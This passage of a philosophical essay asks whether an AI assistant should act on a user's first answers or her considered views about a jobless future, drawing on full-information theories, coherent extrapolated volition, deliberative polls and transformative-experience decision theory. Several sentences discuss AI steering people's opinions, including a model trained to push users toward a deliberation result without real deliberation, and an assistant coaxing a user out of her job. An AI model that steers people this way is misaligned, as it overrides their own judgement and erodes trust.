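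Maya has preferences about the choices in front of her. She wants to be employable next year, she doesn't want to be poor, and she would like more time with her father. These preferences are enough for her assistant to pay for the first term of the course and to ask her representatives who would control the monthly income, but not to tell them which future she wants.

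## The case for deferring to considered views

When Maya told the pollster no, she may have been rejecting a future she pictured as redundancy without pay. If that picture was wrong, an assistant that follows her answer may not get her what she wants. The case for considered views starts from this worry. It has three premises:

1. People want things under descriptions, and a description can be false or leave out something important.
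2. In the rest of life, people defer to their own better-informed judgement over their first reaction.
3. Descriptions of transformed futures are especially likely to be false or incomplete.

If all three are true, Maya's assistant should defer to her better-informed judgement here too. It should treat both her no in the morning and her yes in the evening as provisional, and act on the view she reaches after finding out more and thinking it over.

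In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) gives an example that fits the first premise. Alfred takes his puppy Doggo to the park to make him happy, but Doggo is really a robot that feels nothing, so the trip doesn't give Alfred what he wants. Maya's mistake, if she made one, is harder to identify. "A future in which AI does all paid work" describes many possible futures, some with a monthly income and some without, and she may object to only some of them.

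As for the second premise, people sleep on large purchases and ask for second opinions before surgery, and many countries let customers cancel a contract they signed on the doorstep. These examples support waiting for Maya to make up her mind, but they give much less support to an assistant that predicts what she would conclude and acts on the prediction now, because in each example the person reaches the later judgement herself. The assistant would need to know what counts as "better informed" and what Maya would want if she were.

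The third premise has good evidence behind it, such as healthy people's overly pessimistic predictions about life on dialysis. But better information is harder to get about an economy without jobs, because nobody can introduce Maya to someone who has lived in one, the way a doctor can introduce a patient to people who have been on dialysis for years.

### Full-information theories

Some philosophers have tried to specify what being better informed would involve. In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", and that what is good is what a person would rationally want. In this process, which needs no therapist, the person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at moments when they bear on the desire. Nobody may sway them with prestige, rewards or loaded language. A man who avoids all dogs because one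 bit him might lose his aversion after repeatedly picturing how rarely dogs bite.

Maya's afternoon was vivid enough to meet Brandt's standard, but its writer stipulated the facts and chose flattering scenes. Brandt also counted only the information available from science and public evidence at the time. Even perfect cognitive psychotherapy would therefore give Maya little information about a future without jobs.

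Peter Railton's 1986 version turns the informed self into an adviser. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has full and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body and circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. For Railton, Lonnie's good is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, which in this case is clear fluids.

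Railton asks what the adviser would want for the actual person because the two have different needs. A fully informed Maya would have no use for a course, since she would already know the material, but she might still want the ordinary Maya to take it. She would also know about the ordinary Maya's attachments and have to allow for them, for example if Maya would be miserable away from bookkeeping.

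### Whether one adviser could know every life

Brandt's and Railton's theories require someone who fully appreciates the lives a person could lead. In 1988 David Velleman argued that the same facts can be presented equally vividly in words, pictures or different metaphors, and that each form may arouse different desires. Brandt doesn't specify which form to use. Maya might say yes after picturing a morning with the choir and no after picturing an empty Monday, even though both pictures fit the same facts about the income.

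David Sobel asked in 1994 how an adviser would learn what each life is like. Reports could not fully convey it, and if the adviser lived each life in turn, the earlier ones would affect how the later ones felt. For example, an Amish woman who knows of no other way to live has experiences that an adviser who had already lived fifty other lives could not have. The adviser might forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but it is unclear why a mind that suddenly remembered thousands of lives would judge them well. It might even see any ordinary life the way we see life after a severe brain injury.

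Connie Rosati added in 1995 that appreciating a life can require a particular personality. Someone who loves solitude and someone who loves company would experience the same week without work differently, and nobody can have both temperaments at once. An adviser who could appreciate every life would be so unlike Maya that she could reasonably ask why the adviser's wishes should count as hers.

A defender can reply that few choices require so much knowledge. Lonnie's adviser needs to know about dehydration but does not need to know about every life Lonnie could lead. The relevant facts for Maya's course are mostly the fee, the likely pay and the chance that the income law will pass. People who have lived in two countries also compare them sensibly without having lived in all the others.

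This reply is convincing for Lonnie and fairly convincing for the course. It is weaker for the pollster's question, which compares whole ways of life that might each change Maya's temperament. The defender could settle for an adviser who knows more than Maya but not everything. However, many such advisers are possible, each knowing different things, and they might disagree about paid work.

### Why idealise at all?

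David Enoch raised a more basic objection in 2005. If Maya wants to know the time, she should ask someone with an accurate watch, because there is a correct time whatever anyone thinks. Similarly, we could trust an informed judgement about what is good for her if it were more likely to match some independent fact. But many people who idealise preferences deny that there is such a fact and think that what is good for Maya depends on what she wants. Enoch asked why they don't go by her actual preferences.

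The argument's first premise partly answers this. Correcting Maya's mistake about the income law helps her get the security she already wants, so the correction doesn't require an independent standard of what is good.

This answer justifies correcting mistakes about means, as when someone drinks petrol thinking it is gin. But Carlsmith points out that most idealisation is meant to do much more. One of his examples is Denny, who is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. Denny already knows that giving the money to an anti-malaria charity would probably save several lives, and he would want to donate if he imagined those lives more vividly. Another example is Harriet, who wants a co-worker to suffer but wishes she didn't.

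Neither Denny nor Harriet has a fact wrong. Preferring Denny's vivid judgement to his ordinary one means valuing vividness, and ignoring Harriet's cruelty means giving her wish about her desires priority over the desires themselves. Those may be good choices, but they don't follow from the facts. Maya resembles Denny if her scenario only gave her a clearer picture of things she already knew. In that case, her assistant can't justify following her yes as the correction of a mistake.

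### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known plan for building idealisation into an AI is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's terms, is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on the volition of humanity as a whole. The AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It would act where those wishes agree and leave out any desire that people would not want it to count. For example, if Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes to become someone who never acts from hatred, Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of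 Fred's volition.

Yudkowsky measures how far an extrapolation has moved from the actual person by how hard it would be to explain to them.

| Distance | Yudkowsky's description | How it might apply to Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Short | The person would readily agree after an explanation | She learns that the income law has passed and stops fearing poverty |
| Medium | Long education and argument would make it obvious in hindsight | After years of study, she stops thinking that adults should earn their keep |
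| Long | The person finds it incomprehensible | She wants a way of life for which she has no concepts |

He also names two signs that an extrapolation is unreliable. "Spread" means the extrapolation could come out in several ways, perhaps depending on chance. "Muddle" means the person contradicts themselves, as Maya would if she resented her job while she had it and missed it as soon as it was gone.

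The AI would consider how strong and clear a preference is, as well as how many people share it. A weak, muddled preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, particularly when the extrapolated people are very unlike us. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand. For Yudkowsky, this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

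Yudkowsky wants ordinary helpers to be far more cautious. He thinks a friend should not extrapolate someone's wishes beyond what that person would readily agree to, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering in others' lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky makes an exception for something as powerful as a genie, because he doesn't think a genie would help Fred by warning him about a dangerous wish and then granting it anyway. Maya's assistant pays for courses and writes letters, so the rule for friends suits it better. The assistant could act on a short-distance extrapolation that she can confirm, but not on a medium-distance one that she rejects.

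According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered his 2004 essay obsolete almost immediately. He thought he had confused a process for starting an AI with a description of a good world. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* reserves the idea for an extremely advanced AI that its builders are already extremely confident they can align with complicated goals, and does not propose it as a rule for today's assistants.

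The plan also relies on people's extrapolated wishes agreeing. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that all disagreements are misunderstandings. They think societies hold together because they have ways of resolving conflicts, even when argument can't end the disagreement. They also suspect that aiming for alignment may lead one group to impose its values on others. If they are right, well-informed people might still disagree about paid work. Yudkowsky's AI should then leave the matter open, so the objection shows that the plan might achieve little, not that it would force an answer on everyone.

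### One new question at a time

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed a much smaller step, which he calls "one-step hypotheticals". He considers how people, as they are, would respond to a single question that is new to them, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights, rather than what they would want if they were wiser.

Armstrong starts from the observation that people have only a few of their preferences in mind at any moment. A friend's question, an email or something on television can bring another one up. It makes the person think of some simplified model of the world and judge one set of situations in it better than another. If $h$ is the question, $M$ the model and $J$ the judgement, the AI has to estimate the map

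$$h \mapsto (M, J),$$

where the sign of $J$ shows which situations the person prefers and its size shows how strongly. The pollster's question might make Maya think of her mortgage and judge the workless future worse. A question about whether her nephew should have to work night shifts might make her think of her family and judge it better.

Each question must be short and the first of its kind within a period such as a week, so that the AI doesn't change the person while finding out what they think. The pollster's question would qualify if Maya had never considered a future without paid work. Her afternoon in the scenario would not, because it gave the writer hours to change her.

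Each question must be the first one Maya hears, so nobody can ask her all of them. By the second question, she has already heard the first. The AI must therefore predict nearly all of her answers, and she can directly confirm only a few. This makes the proposal harder to check than it first appears, though predicting how Maya would answer one question next week is much easier than predicting what she would want after centuries of reflection.

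When a reader asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make up new ones, Armstrong accepted that they do some of both. He expects the answers to depend on timing and wording, and to contradict each other more than answers to familiar questions do, but he doesn't expect them to be random. If Maya favoured a future without work in her answers to forty different questions and rejected it in two, the assistant would have learnt something about her. If her answers split evenly, the questions may have created the preferences she expressed.

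### Procedures that branch

Even wise and patient reflection can lead someone to different values depending on the order in which they take in the same information. Suppose Maya plans to read a memoir by a woman who flourished after leaving work at forty and a history of a town whose only mine closed. If she reads the memoir first, she may attribute the town's troubles to poverty. If she reads the history first, she may see the memoirist as a lucky exception.

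Carlsmith argues that the facts don't determine which idealisation procedure is the right one. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She might call it brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards she would say it had opened her eyes. Whether her idealised self is an egoist or an altruist depends on whether the procedure includes the novel.

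There seem to be three ways to choose a procedure, and Carlsmith finds problems with each. The first is to find a procedure that is best for everyone, whatever they think of it. Full information is the most promising candidate. But a mind that could hold it all might need a brain the size of a galaxy, and people might find its favourite world meaningless. Full information also wouldn't settle conflicts between that mind's basic values.

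The second way is to use the procedure the person currently favours. This respects Maya, but she may be as divided about how to reflect as she is about work. She could also choose badly, for example by picking a procedure that makes her present beliefs permanent before she has learnt much. The third is to use the procedure she would favour if she were idealised. This is either circular or permits almost any procedure, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips could endorse the brainwashing.

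The usual reply is that the paths may converge. Perhaps Maya would reach the same view whichever book she read first, if she read enough of them. Carlsmith allows that this might happen, and thinks that partial agreement would also be useful. Very few of anyone's plausible idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so doing so would be a mistake even if those selves disagreed about much else. Similarly, most of Maya's possible reflective selves might agree that nobody should lose their home but disagree about whether paid work should exist.

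When a person's hypothetical selves disagree, someone has to choose which of them to listen to. Carlsmith thinks the actual person should choose, with her hypothetical selves as advisers. This is a serious problem for an AI that claims to calculate what she really wants, because whoever programmed its procedure will already have made some of these choices for her.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested taking small steps, each of which the person approves before taking the next. Carlsmith thought this a reasonable process to defer to. Maya could also choose in advance how her assistant should treat her answers. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guidance that people authorise, to bring their immediate actions into line with their higher-order goals, from goals that others define or enforce for them. If Maya tells her assistant to wait a month before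 acting on anything she says about the future of work, waiting follows both her present preference and her wish to reflect. If she refuses to give such an instruction, the argument for considered views gives the assistant a reason to suggest one but no right to impose it.

### What would make a scenario answer considered

A scenario can be one of these small steps. We would have good reason to count Maya's yes as a considered view if it met five conditions, but it met none of them that afternoon.

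| Condition | What went wrong in the afternoon | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate content | The writer stipulated the income | Checkable facts, with guesses labelled as guesses |
| Competing scenarios | Maya saw one pleasant week | Equally vivid scenarios from people who disagree |
| Time | She had a few hours | Several weeks of ordinary life, and chances to talk to others |
| Freedom to reject the premise | Nobody asked if she believed it | An invitation to say what she doubts and to answer on her own assumptions |
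| Endorsement after leaving | She answered inside the scenario | The same question later, when she is speaking as herself |

Accuracy is the hardest condition to meet for a transformed future, because much of any description of one has to be guesswork. The writer can still separate what economists know about existing cash payments from speculation about a society where everyone depends on them. Maya can then say how her answer would change if a particular guess were wrong. "Yes, if no government could stop the income" is more useful than a plain yes, and accurate information may not allow her to give a more definite answer.

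Competing scenarios must include good and bad versions of both the present and the future. If Maya compares a lovely week without work to her most tedious week at the office, the comparison is unfair even if both descriptions are true. She should also be able to choose something other than the options offered. She might want AI to do the work nobody enjoys while people keep the rest, an answer the pollster's question did not allow.

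When Maya is asked later, she has had time to recall objections she forgot while absorbed in the story, and she can answer as herself. If she then says she understands why her imagined self was happy but would still vote against that future, her assistant should record that vote.

Choosing these conditions is a value judgement too. Someone could sincerely trust her first reactions and believe that a month of reflection would talk her out of the truth. The best defence of the conditions is that none of them favours a yes or a no, so people on both sides of the argument about work have reason to accept them. They also leave the conclusion to Maya, so an assistant that followed them would never need to claim that it knew her mind better than she did.

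### Deliberative polls

Researchers already use several of these conditions in deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford. They survey a representative sample of people, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together in small groups to discuss the issue and question competing experts. Then they survey the same people again. Participants speak as themselves throughout, unlike those in Future Design.

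*Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's research centre CDDRL, describes a poll on AI agents that the university ran with Meta in October 2024. About 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey deliberated, and about 1,000 others only answered the surveys. Support fell for the claims that people will feel less lonely with AI and that more proactive agents are intrusive, and it rose for the claim that AI agents help people become more creative. In Turkey, the share of participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%.

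That increase is a change in behaviour, which is often more convincing than a change in what people say. But people who try an AI tool after discussing AI tools may just be curious. CDDRL mentions no later survey, so the poll shows what people thought after deliberating, but not whether those views lasted.

In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in another poll on AI agents. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants were cautious about using agents for medical or financial tasks but open to it if there were safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they wanted agents to learn about their culture by asking them rather than inferring it from their location or language. Participants in the 2024 poll similarly wanted AI to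 ask clarifying questions before producing anything. An AI company that deferred to these considered views would build assistants that check with people instead of guessing what they want.

The polls' subjects are much closer to ordinary life than Maya's is. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a third poll, about a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions in areas such as work, housing and healthcare. People deliberating about a law like that can draw on their own experience of landlords and employers, but that experience would help them much less with a future without paid work.

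How people change their minds during deliberation matters, because group pressure could move them rather than good arguments. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that changes of opinion were related to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments. This is encouraging, but a correlation doesn't rule out that some participants followed the most confident speaker.

### Talking to an AI instead

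A deliberative poll is expensive, and Maya's assistant can't convene one whenever she is unsure, but it could discuss the question with her itself. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested whether conversations with AI change people's views the way deliberative polls do. They chose 65 proposals from four earlier American polls and had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models. Three-quarters discussed the proposals, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked about travel.

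Support for a proposal tended to move in the same direction after the AI conversations as it had in the deliberative polls. No such pattern appeared among people who had talked about travel. Hewitt and colleagues see the polls as a fair standard because people can agree that a process is legitimate without agreeing on which way it should move opinion.

But the AI conversations did not bring people closer together. In the original polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the AI conversations, it changed by only 0.03, which could easily be chance. Unlike a person alone with a chatbot, people in a deliberative poll have to answer someone who disagrees with them. Hewitt and colleagues also warn that very different thinking can produce a similar change in opinion, and advise developers not to train models to match the polls.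 A model could learn to push people towards the usual result of deliberation without getting them to deliberate.

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried giving the AI a smaller role, telling it to ask questions and not to argue. They gave each of their American participants a short, neutral briefing on one of three policies: police use of live facial recognition, work requirements for Medicaid health insurance, or ending federal funding for public broadcasting. Participants rated the policy on a seven-point scale and then spent seven minutes in one of three ways.

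Some participants talked to an AI that asked what they thought, what they knew versus assumed, and how someone on the other side might reason. Others answered similar questions alone, in writing. The rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then rated the policy again, discussed it online in groups of three, and gave a final rating. The results cover 1,173 people in 391 groups.

| Activity before the discussion | Changed their rating | Moved between for, neutral and against | Average movement by the end, in points |
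|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to the AI | 30.1% | 13.8% | 0.73 |
| Writing alone | 23.0% | 7.4% | 0.76 |
| Unrelated video | 17.4% | 6.4% | 0.79 |

*The first two columns of results compare ratings from before and after the seven minutes. The last covers the whole session and counts movement in either direction.*

More than one in six people changed their rating after watching a video about something else, so the AI conversation accounts for only about 13 percentage points of the 30.1%. That difference had disappeared by the end, because people who had watched the video moved more during the group discussion. Overall, all three sets of participants moved by about the same amount and in the same direction. On average, they became more opposed to facial recognition and to the work requirements, and their views on broadcasting hardly changed.

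Li and colleagues think the AI may have led people to work through part of the argument on their own before discussing it with others. They don't count a change of view as good in itself, since it could come from reflection or from steering. They take the similar totals as a sign that the AI did not systematically steer people. The totals are evidence against strong steering whose effect lasted through the discussion. But everyone had also talked with two other people by the final rating, and that discussion could have undone the effect of weaker steering. To rule that out, the researchers would need to follow people who reflected with the AI and then had no discussion.

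Talking to the AI also seems to have improved the group discussions. About 62% of the groups that had done so scored above the typical video group on a standard measure of how well people justify their views and respect others' arguments. The gain came from groups whose members disagreed. Writing alone brought no clear improvement, and it left people with more extreme views than the video did. However, the same AI model that guided the reflection also scored the discussions, so its scores may be biased towards the kind of talk it had encouraged. Its scores did agree well with those of another model and with human ratings of 108 messages.

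Maya's assistant could ask her the same questions in seven minutes. They would help her notice that she had assumed the income would last, and imagine why her nephew might long for a future she dreads. But her answer might still not be a considered view. Li and colleagues' participants gave all three ratings in a session of about half an hour, so nobody knows how many of the 30.1% would have given the same answer a week later.

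## Futures that would change the person judging them

Maya could have accurate facts, several competing scenarios and months to think, and still be unable to tell whether a life without paid work would be good for her. Living that life might teach her things she couldn't learn in advance. It might also change what she counts as a good life, so she would later judge her decision by different standards from the ones she used to make it.

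Philosophers call an experience transformative when it teaches someone what they couldn't have known without having it and also changes their preferences. L. A. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, gives the example of having a first child. Paul thinks nobody can know beforehand what it is like to have a baby of their own, and many parents end up with different priorities. Paul compares them to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows every scientific fact about colour, but she learns what seeing red is like only when she leaves. Until then, she can't know whether she will find it joyful or frightening.

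### Why the usual calculation breaks down

In the standard theory of rational choice, a person picks the option with the highest expected value,

$$EV = \sum_{o} P(o)\,V(o),$$

where $P(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if they take that option, and $V(o)$ is how much they value it. Rough figures are good enough. Paul argues that people who are deciding whether to have a child cannot supply even those:

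1. They usually decide by imagining what being a parent would be like for them.
2. Nobody can know what that is like before having a child.
3. So they can't put even an approximate value on it.
4. Without that value, they can't work out which option is better.

People who decide this way are therefore not choosing rationally, whether or not they have a child. The argument doesn't apply to people with a different kind of reason, such as needing an heir.

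Rules for choosing under ignorance don't help either. Picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, for example, still requires knowing how bad each outcome is. Paul imagines a visitor to Australia who has never eaten Vegemite, a savoury spread. The visitor can list "delicious" and "disgusting" as possibilities without knowing how delicious or how disgusting it might be.

Changing values cause a further problem. Even if Maya knew exactly how her life would go, she would have to choose between her present and later values, because the formula uses only one set. Strohmaier and Messerli note in *Preference Change* that decision theorists have mostly assumed that preferences stay the same, in which case this choice doesn't arise.

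### Uncertainty about one's own values

One reply to Paul is that people can treat their future values like tomorrow's weather, as something uncertain that they can still assign probabilities to. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives the example of someone who is thinking of adopting a child and asks existing parents how much they value being parents. Suppose 30% of them put it at −12, 60% at 3 and 10% at 10. Using these shares as probabilities gives

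$$0.3(-12) + 0.6(3) + 0.1(10) = -0.8.$$

If staying childless is worth 0, the person should not adopt. They still don't know what being a parent is like, but for the calculation they only need to know how much they would value it.

Paul objects that deciding by statistics ignores the feelings of the person choosing. She imagines Anne, who has always expected that a child would make her miserable but has one because the statistics favour parenthood. Pettigrew answers that people consult such statistics as evidence of what they themselves would value. This seems right, since someone who asks friends with similar tastes about a film is still choosing for herself.

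The philosopher Sarah Moss worries, more practically, that the figures may come from people unlike the person deciding. Adoptive parents may value parenthood quite differently from parents in general. Someone considering adoption who can't rule this out doesn't know her own odds and so, Moss thinks, can't use them as a reason to act. Pettigrew points out that the same reasoning would stop a doctor from relying on a trial in which a treatment cured 98% of patients, since her own patient might be unusual.

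This problem is much worse for Maya's assistant, because nobody it could ask has lived in an economy without jobs. It can still try a wide range of values and see which decisions depend on them. Paying for the first term of the course probably makes sense across most of the range, but supporting a permanent ban on automation doesn't.

### What a scenario can convey

Some philosophers think people can know more beforehand than Paul allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several of their arguments. Elizabeth Harman thinks that caring for a much younger sibling gives some idea of parenthood. Nate Sharadin points out that people know parents lose sleep and money, and may already know how that feels. Amy Kind thinks a person with a good imagination could start from babysitting and gradually work up to imagining being a parent. Nomy Arpaly thinks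 people fail to foresee what an experience would be like because they miss details. For example, few people have considered that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach.

A good scenario can help in all these ways. Maya can use hers to learn when the income would arrive, build on her memories of holidays and sick leave, and notice that her friends would be free on weekday mornings too.

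Paul could accept this, because she thinks an experience isn't transformative for someone who already knows enough about it. The change in values is harder to convey. According to Paul, people can imagine their present selves in a new situation, but they can't take on the outlook of a very different future self. Maya probably spent the afternoon imagining her present self, a bookkeeper, with a week off. The writer could have added a line in which her future self says she never misses the office, but that would have been a guess about Maya's future values, and reading it would not have given her those values.

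If Paul is right, Maya's yes is good evidence of how she reacts now to some features of that life, but poor evidence of how much she would value it after ten years. Her no has the same weakness, since she can't know the value of what she is refusing. The size of this gap is partly an empirical question. The Templeton Foundation describes a project in which Paul and a collaborator survey parents before and after a birth, to see whether they feel they have learnt something they couldn't have learnt otherwise. That feeling wouldn't prove Paul's claim, because parents may forget how much they knew beforehand.

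Maya can't know what the new life would be like, but she can know whether she wants to find out, and Paul's own solution is that she can rationally choose on that basis. Her yes may have meant only that she wanted to find out. Pettigrew objects that this solution leaves out the unknown value that caused the problem. Wanting to find out is also a weak reason for ending everyone else's job.

*Choosing to be changed* recommends that people also consult their present commitments. In its example, Julia, a doctor in a small English town, can't know how working in wartime Syria would change her. But she values being a doctor and helping people in need, which gives her a good reason to go. Maya could reason from her wishes to look after her father and to pay her own way, though these might favor opposite choices.

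### A person as a group of selves

To decide between present and later values, Pettigrew treats a person as a group of selves who exist at different times. The present self decides on behalf of the whole group, rather as a chief executive does for a company. It relies on its own beliefs about what will happen, but it scores each possible future $s$ with a weighted average of the values of the selves in that future:

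$$U(s) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,U_i(s), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1,$$

where $U_i(s)$ is how much self $i$ values that future and $\alpha_i$ is that self's weight.

Suppose Maya is choosing between staying as she is and transforming, and only her present self and one later self count.

| Option | Present self's score | Later self's score |
|---|---|---|
| Stay as she is | 6 | 6 |
| Transform | 2 | 9 |

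If the present self has weight $w$, the later self has weight $1-w$. Staying scores 6 whatever the weights are, while transforming scores

$$2w + 9(1-w) = 9 - 7w.$$

Transforming scores more than 6 only if $w$ is below 3/7, or about 43%. With equal weights, it scores 5.5, so Maya should stay as she is. If the later self has twice the weight of the present one, it scores about 6.7, so she should transform.

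The score of 9 is based on the assumption that Maya knows how she would turn out. Suppose instead that she has a 70% chance of valuing the new life at 9 and a 30% chance of valuing it at 3. The later self's expected score falls to 7.2, and transforming scores higher only if the present self's weight is below about 23%.

Each later self scores only the life she is living, so it doesn't matter how a transformed Maya would rate the life she gave up. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, also holds that how people would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant. If this is right, "having lived there, I would want to stay" is the wrong test, because it compares both lives from the transformed Maya's viewpoint. The calculation should compare how good the new life is for the Maya who transforms with how good the old one is for the Maya who doesn't.

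### Whether the scores are comparable

The example works only if the later self's 9 and the present self's 6 are on the same scale. Pettigrew measures how much people value something by the risks they would take to get it. Suppose Maya's best outcome scores 10 and her worst scores 0. If she is indifferent between a guaranteed week with the choir and a gamble with a 75% chance of the best outcome and a 25% chance of the worst, the week scores 7.5. But the 10 and the 0 are arbitrary, so the later Maya's scores might be on a different scale from the present Maya's.

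Suppose the transformed Maya's 9 is only a 7 on the present Maya's scale. Transforming then wins only if the present Maya's weight is below 20%. If the 9 is a 6 or less on that scale, transforming can't win at any weight.

Pettigrew rejects the obvious fix of scoring every self's worst outcome as 0 and best outcome as 1, because imagining a more horrible fate would then make a person seem to value lemon ice cream more than before. He proposes instead that the later self compare differences in value. The later Maya might judge, for example, that her liking for a life without work has grown by as much as the strength of her earlier preference for a good job over a dull one. Two suitable judgements of this kind would put both selves on one scale. But Maya has to decide before the later self exists to make these judgements.

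Paul has questioned whether such comparisons make sense. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, adds that gambles are a poor measure when risk is part of what people value. Mountaineers, for instance, would value a climb differently if it held no danger. If Maya is partly drawn to the new life because she can't predict who she would become, her attitude to gambles won't show how much she values it.

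The recommendation can also depend on how detailed the descriptions of the options are. Pettigrew's remedy is to add detail until adding more wouldn't change how any self scores an option. For Maya, that would mean specifying who controls the income and much else that nobody knows.

### Setting the weights

Following Parfit, Pettigrew gives more weight to selves who are more closely connected to the present one. Selves are connected when they share memories, beliefs and values, or when one has made sacrifices that benefit the other. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he accepts that this "leaves a lot of wiggle room". In Maya's example, giving her present self 40% of the weight favours transforming, while giving it 45% favours staying, so two people who accept the theory could still advise her differently.

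Weighting by connection gives Maya less reason to choose a future that would transform her. The more she changed, the less she would share with her later self, and the less that self's happiness would count. In an extreme case, she might give it no weight. Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears losing his ideals. He tells his wife that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

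Paul objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves like other people rather than as parts of one integrated self. Still, Pettigrew's approach makes the conflict between selves explicit. If an assistant followed only Maya's morning answer, it would give her later self zero weight, and it would do the same to her present self if it followed only her predicted later values.

Past selves may count too. Pettigrew describes Blandine, who made sacrifices for years to become a musician and then suddenly came to prefer physics. He thinks she may reasonably give some weight to the earlier selves whose efforts benefited her. Brandt, by contrast, thought it strange to base a decision even partly on what one wanted ten years ago. On Pettigrew's view, Maya could give some weight to the younger self who gave up her evenings to qualify as a bookkeeper. Her reason would be gratitude, not a wish to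 recover a past investment.

### Wanting what one can get

Even if the scores are comparable, the way the later self came to give a 9 may make that score unreliable. People often come to want what their circumstances allow, and philosophers call these wants adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A woman whose family never let her study may sincerely say that she has no wish to. If she would eagerly accept a college place once she could take it, her contentment is a poor guide to what she would want with more options.

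Suppose AI takes over Maya's job whether she likes it or not, and five years later she says she never cared for bookkeeping. She may have discovered that life without it is better than she expected, as many dialysis patients would say of life on dialysis. Or she may have stopped wanting something she couldn't have. Her AI assistant could learn more by finding her a real chance to go back and seeing whether she takes it.

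But her morning answer could be adaptive too. Maya has needed a wage all her adult life, and people who have to work are better off if they learn to value work. If a preference were worthless whenever circumstances had shaped it, hardly any preference would count. The objection gives an assistant reason to ask what someone would want with more options, whichever answer they gave.

Later contentment can't justify a change on its own, because a different choice might have left the person just as content. Pettigrew discusses Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. A child conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, while a child conceived in three months would face no such risk. She would love whichever child she had and be glad she hadn't had the other, so her future gladness is no reason to conceive now.

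People can even be glad of the worse option. Pettigrew imagines a cafeteria with two set menus:

- The first is a pill that makes people love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, followed by the sorbet.
- The second is a pill that makes people hate lemon sorbet, and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less, followed by the ice cream.

Diners who take the second menu are glad they didn't get the sorbet, while those who take the first wish they had the ice cream. The first menu is still obviously better, because the diners who take it love what they are eating.

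The same problem affects nudges, policies that steer people towards one choice while leaving the others open. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed testing whether nudges make people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses Paul and Sunstein's worry that if a nudge changes people's values, they may approve of it afterwards only because of that change. An assistant that coaxed Maya out of her job and then asked whether she was happy would have the same difficulty.

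### Education and conditioning

In the hardest cases, the later self is fully satisfied and has plenty of options. Suppose Maya stops working and studies music for three years. She learns to hear things in a Bach cantata that she used to miss, and comes to prefer rehearsing to any paid job. Now suppose she isn't taught, and a company instead gives her a pleasant drug at every rehearsal until she has the same preference and enjoys her afternoons just as much. In both cases, present Maya scores the future at 2 and later Maya scores it at 9.

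Pettigrew's weighted average can't distinguish these cases. The scores are the same, and so are the weights if both later selves have the same amount in common with the present one. If Maya dislikes the idea of the drug, she can give that future a lower score. But then conditioning is worse only because she minds it, and many people would think it was worse even if she didn't.

Perhaps the educated Maya differs from the conditioned Maya in having reasons. She can point to what she hears in the music, and a friend can argue with her. The conditioned Maya can say only that she enjoys rehearsals. But a lot of good education works through habit and praise, as when children learn to like reading. People can also acquire reasons along with a bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Jennifer Morton's point that students may enter elite universities with no wish to protect the elite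 and leave with an interest in doing so. These students could probably give a good defense of their new views.

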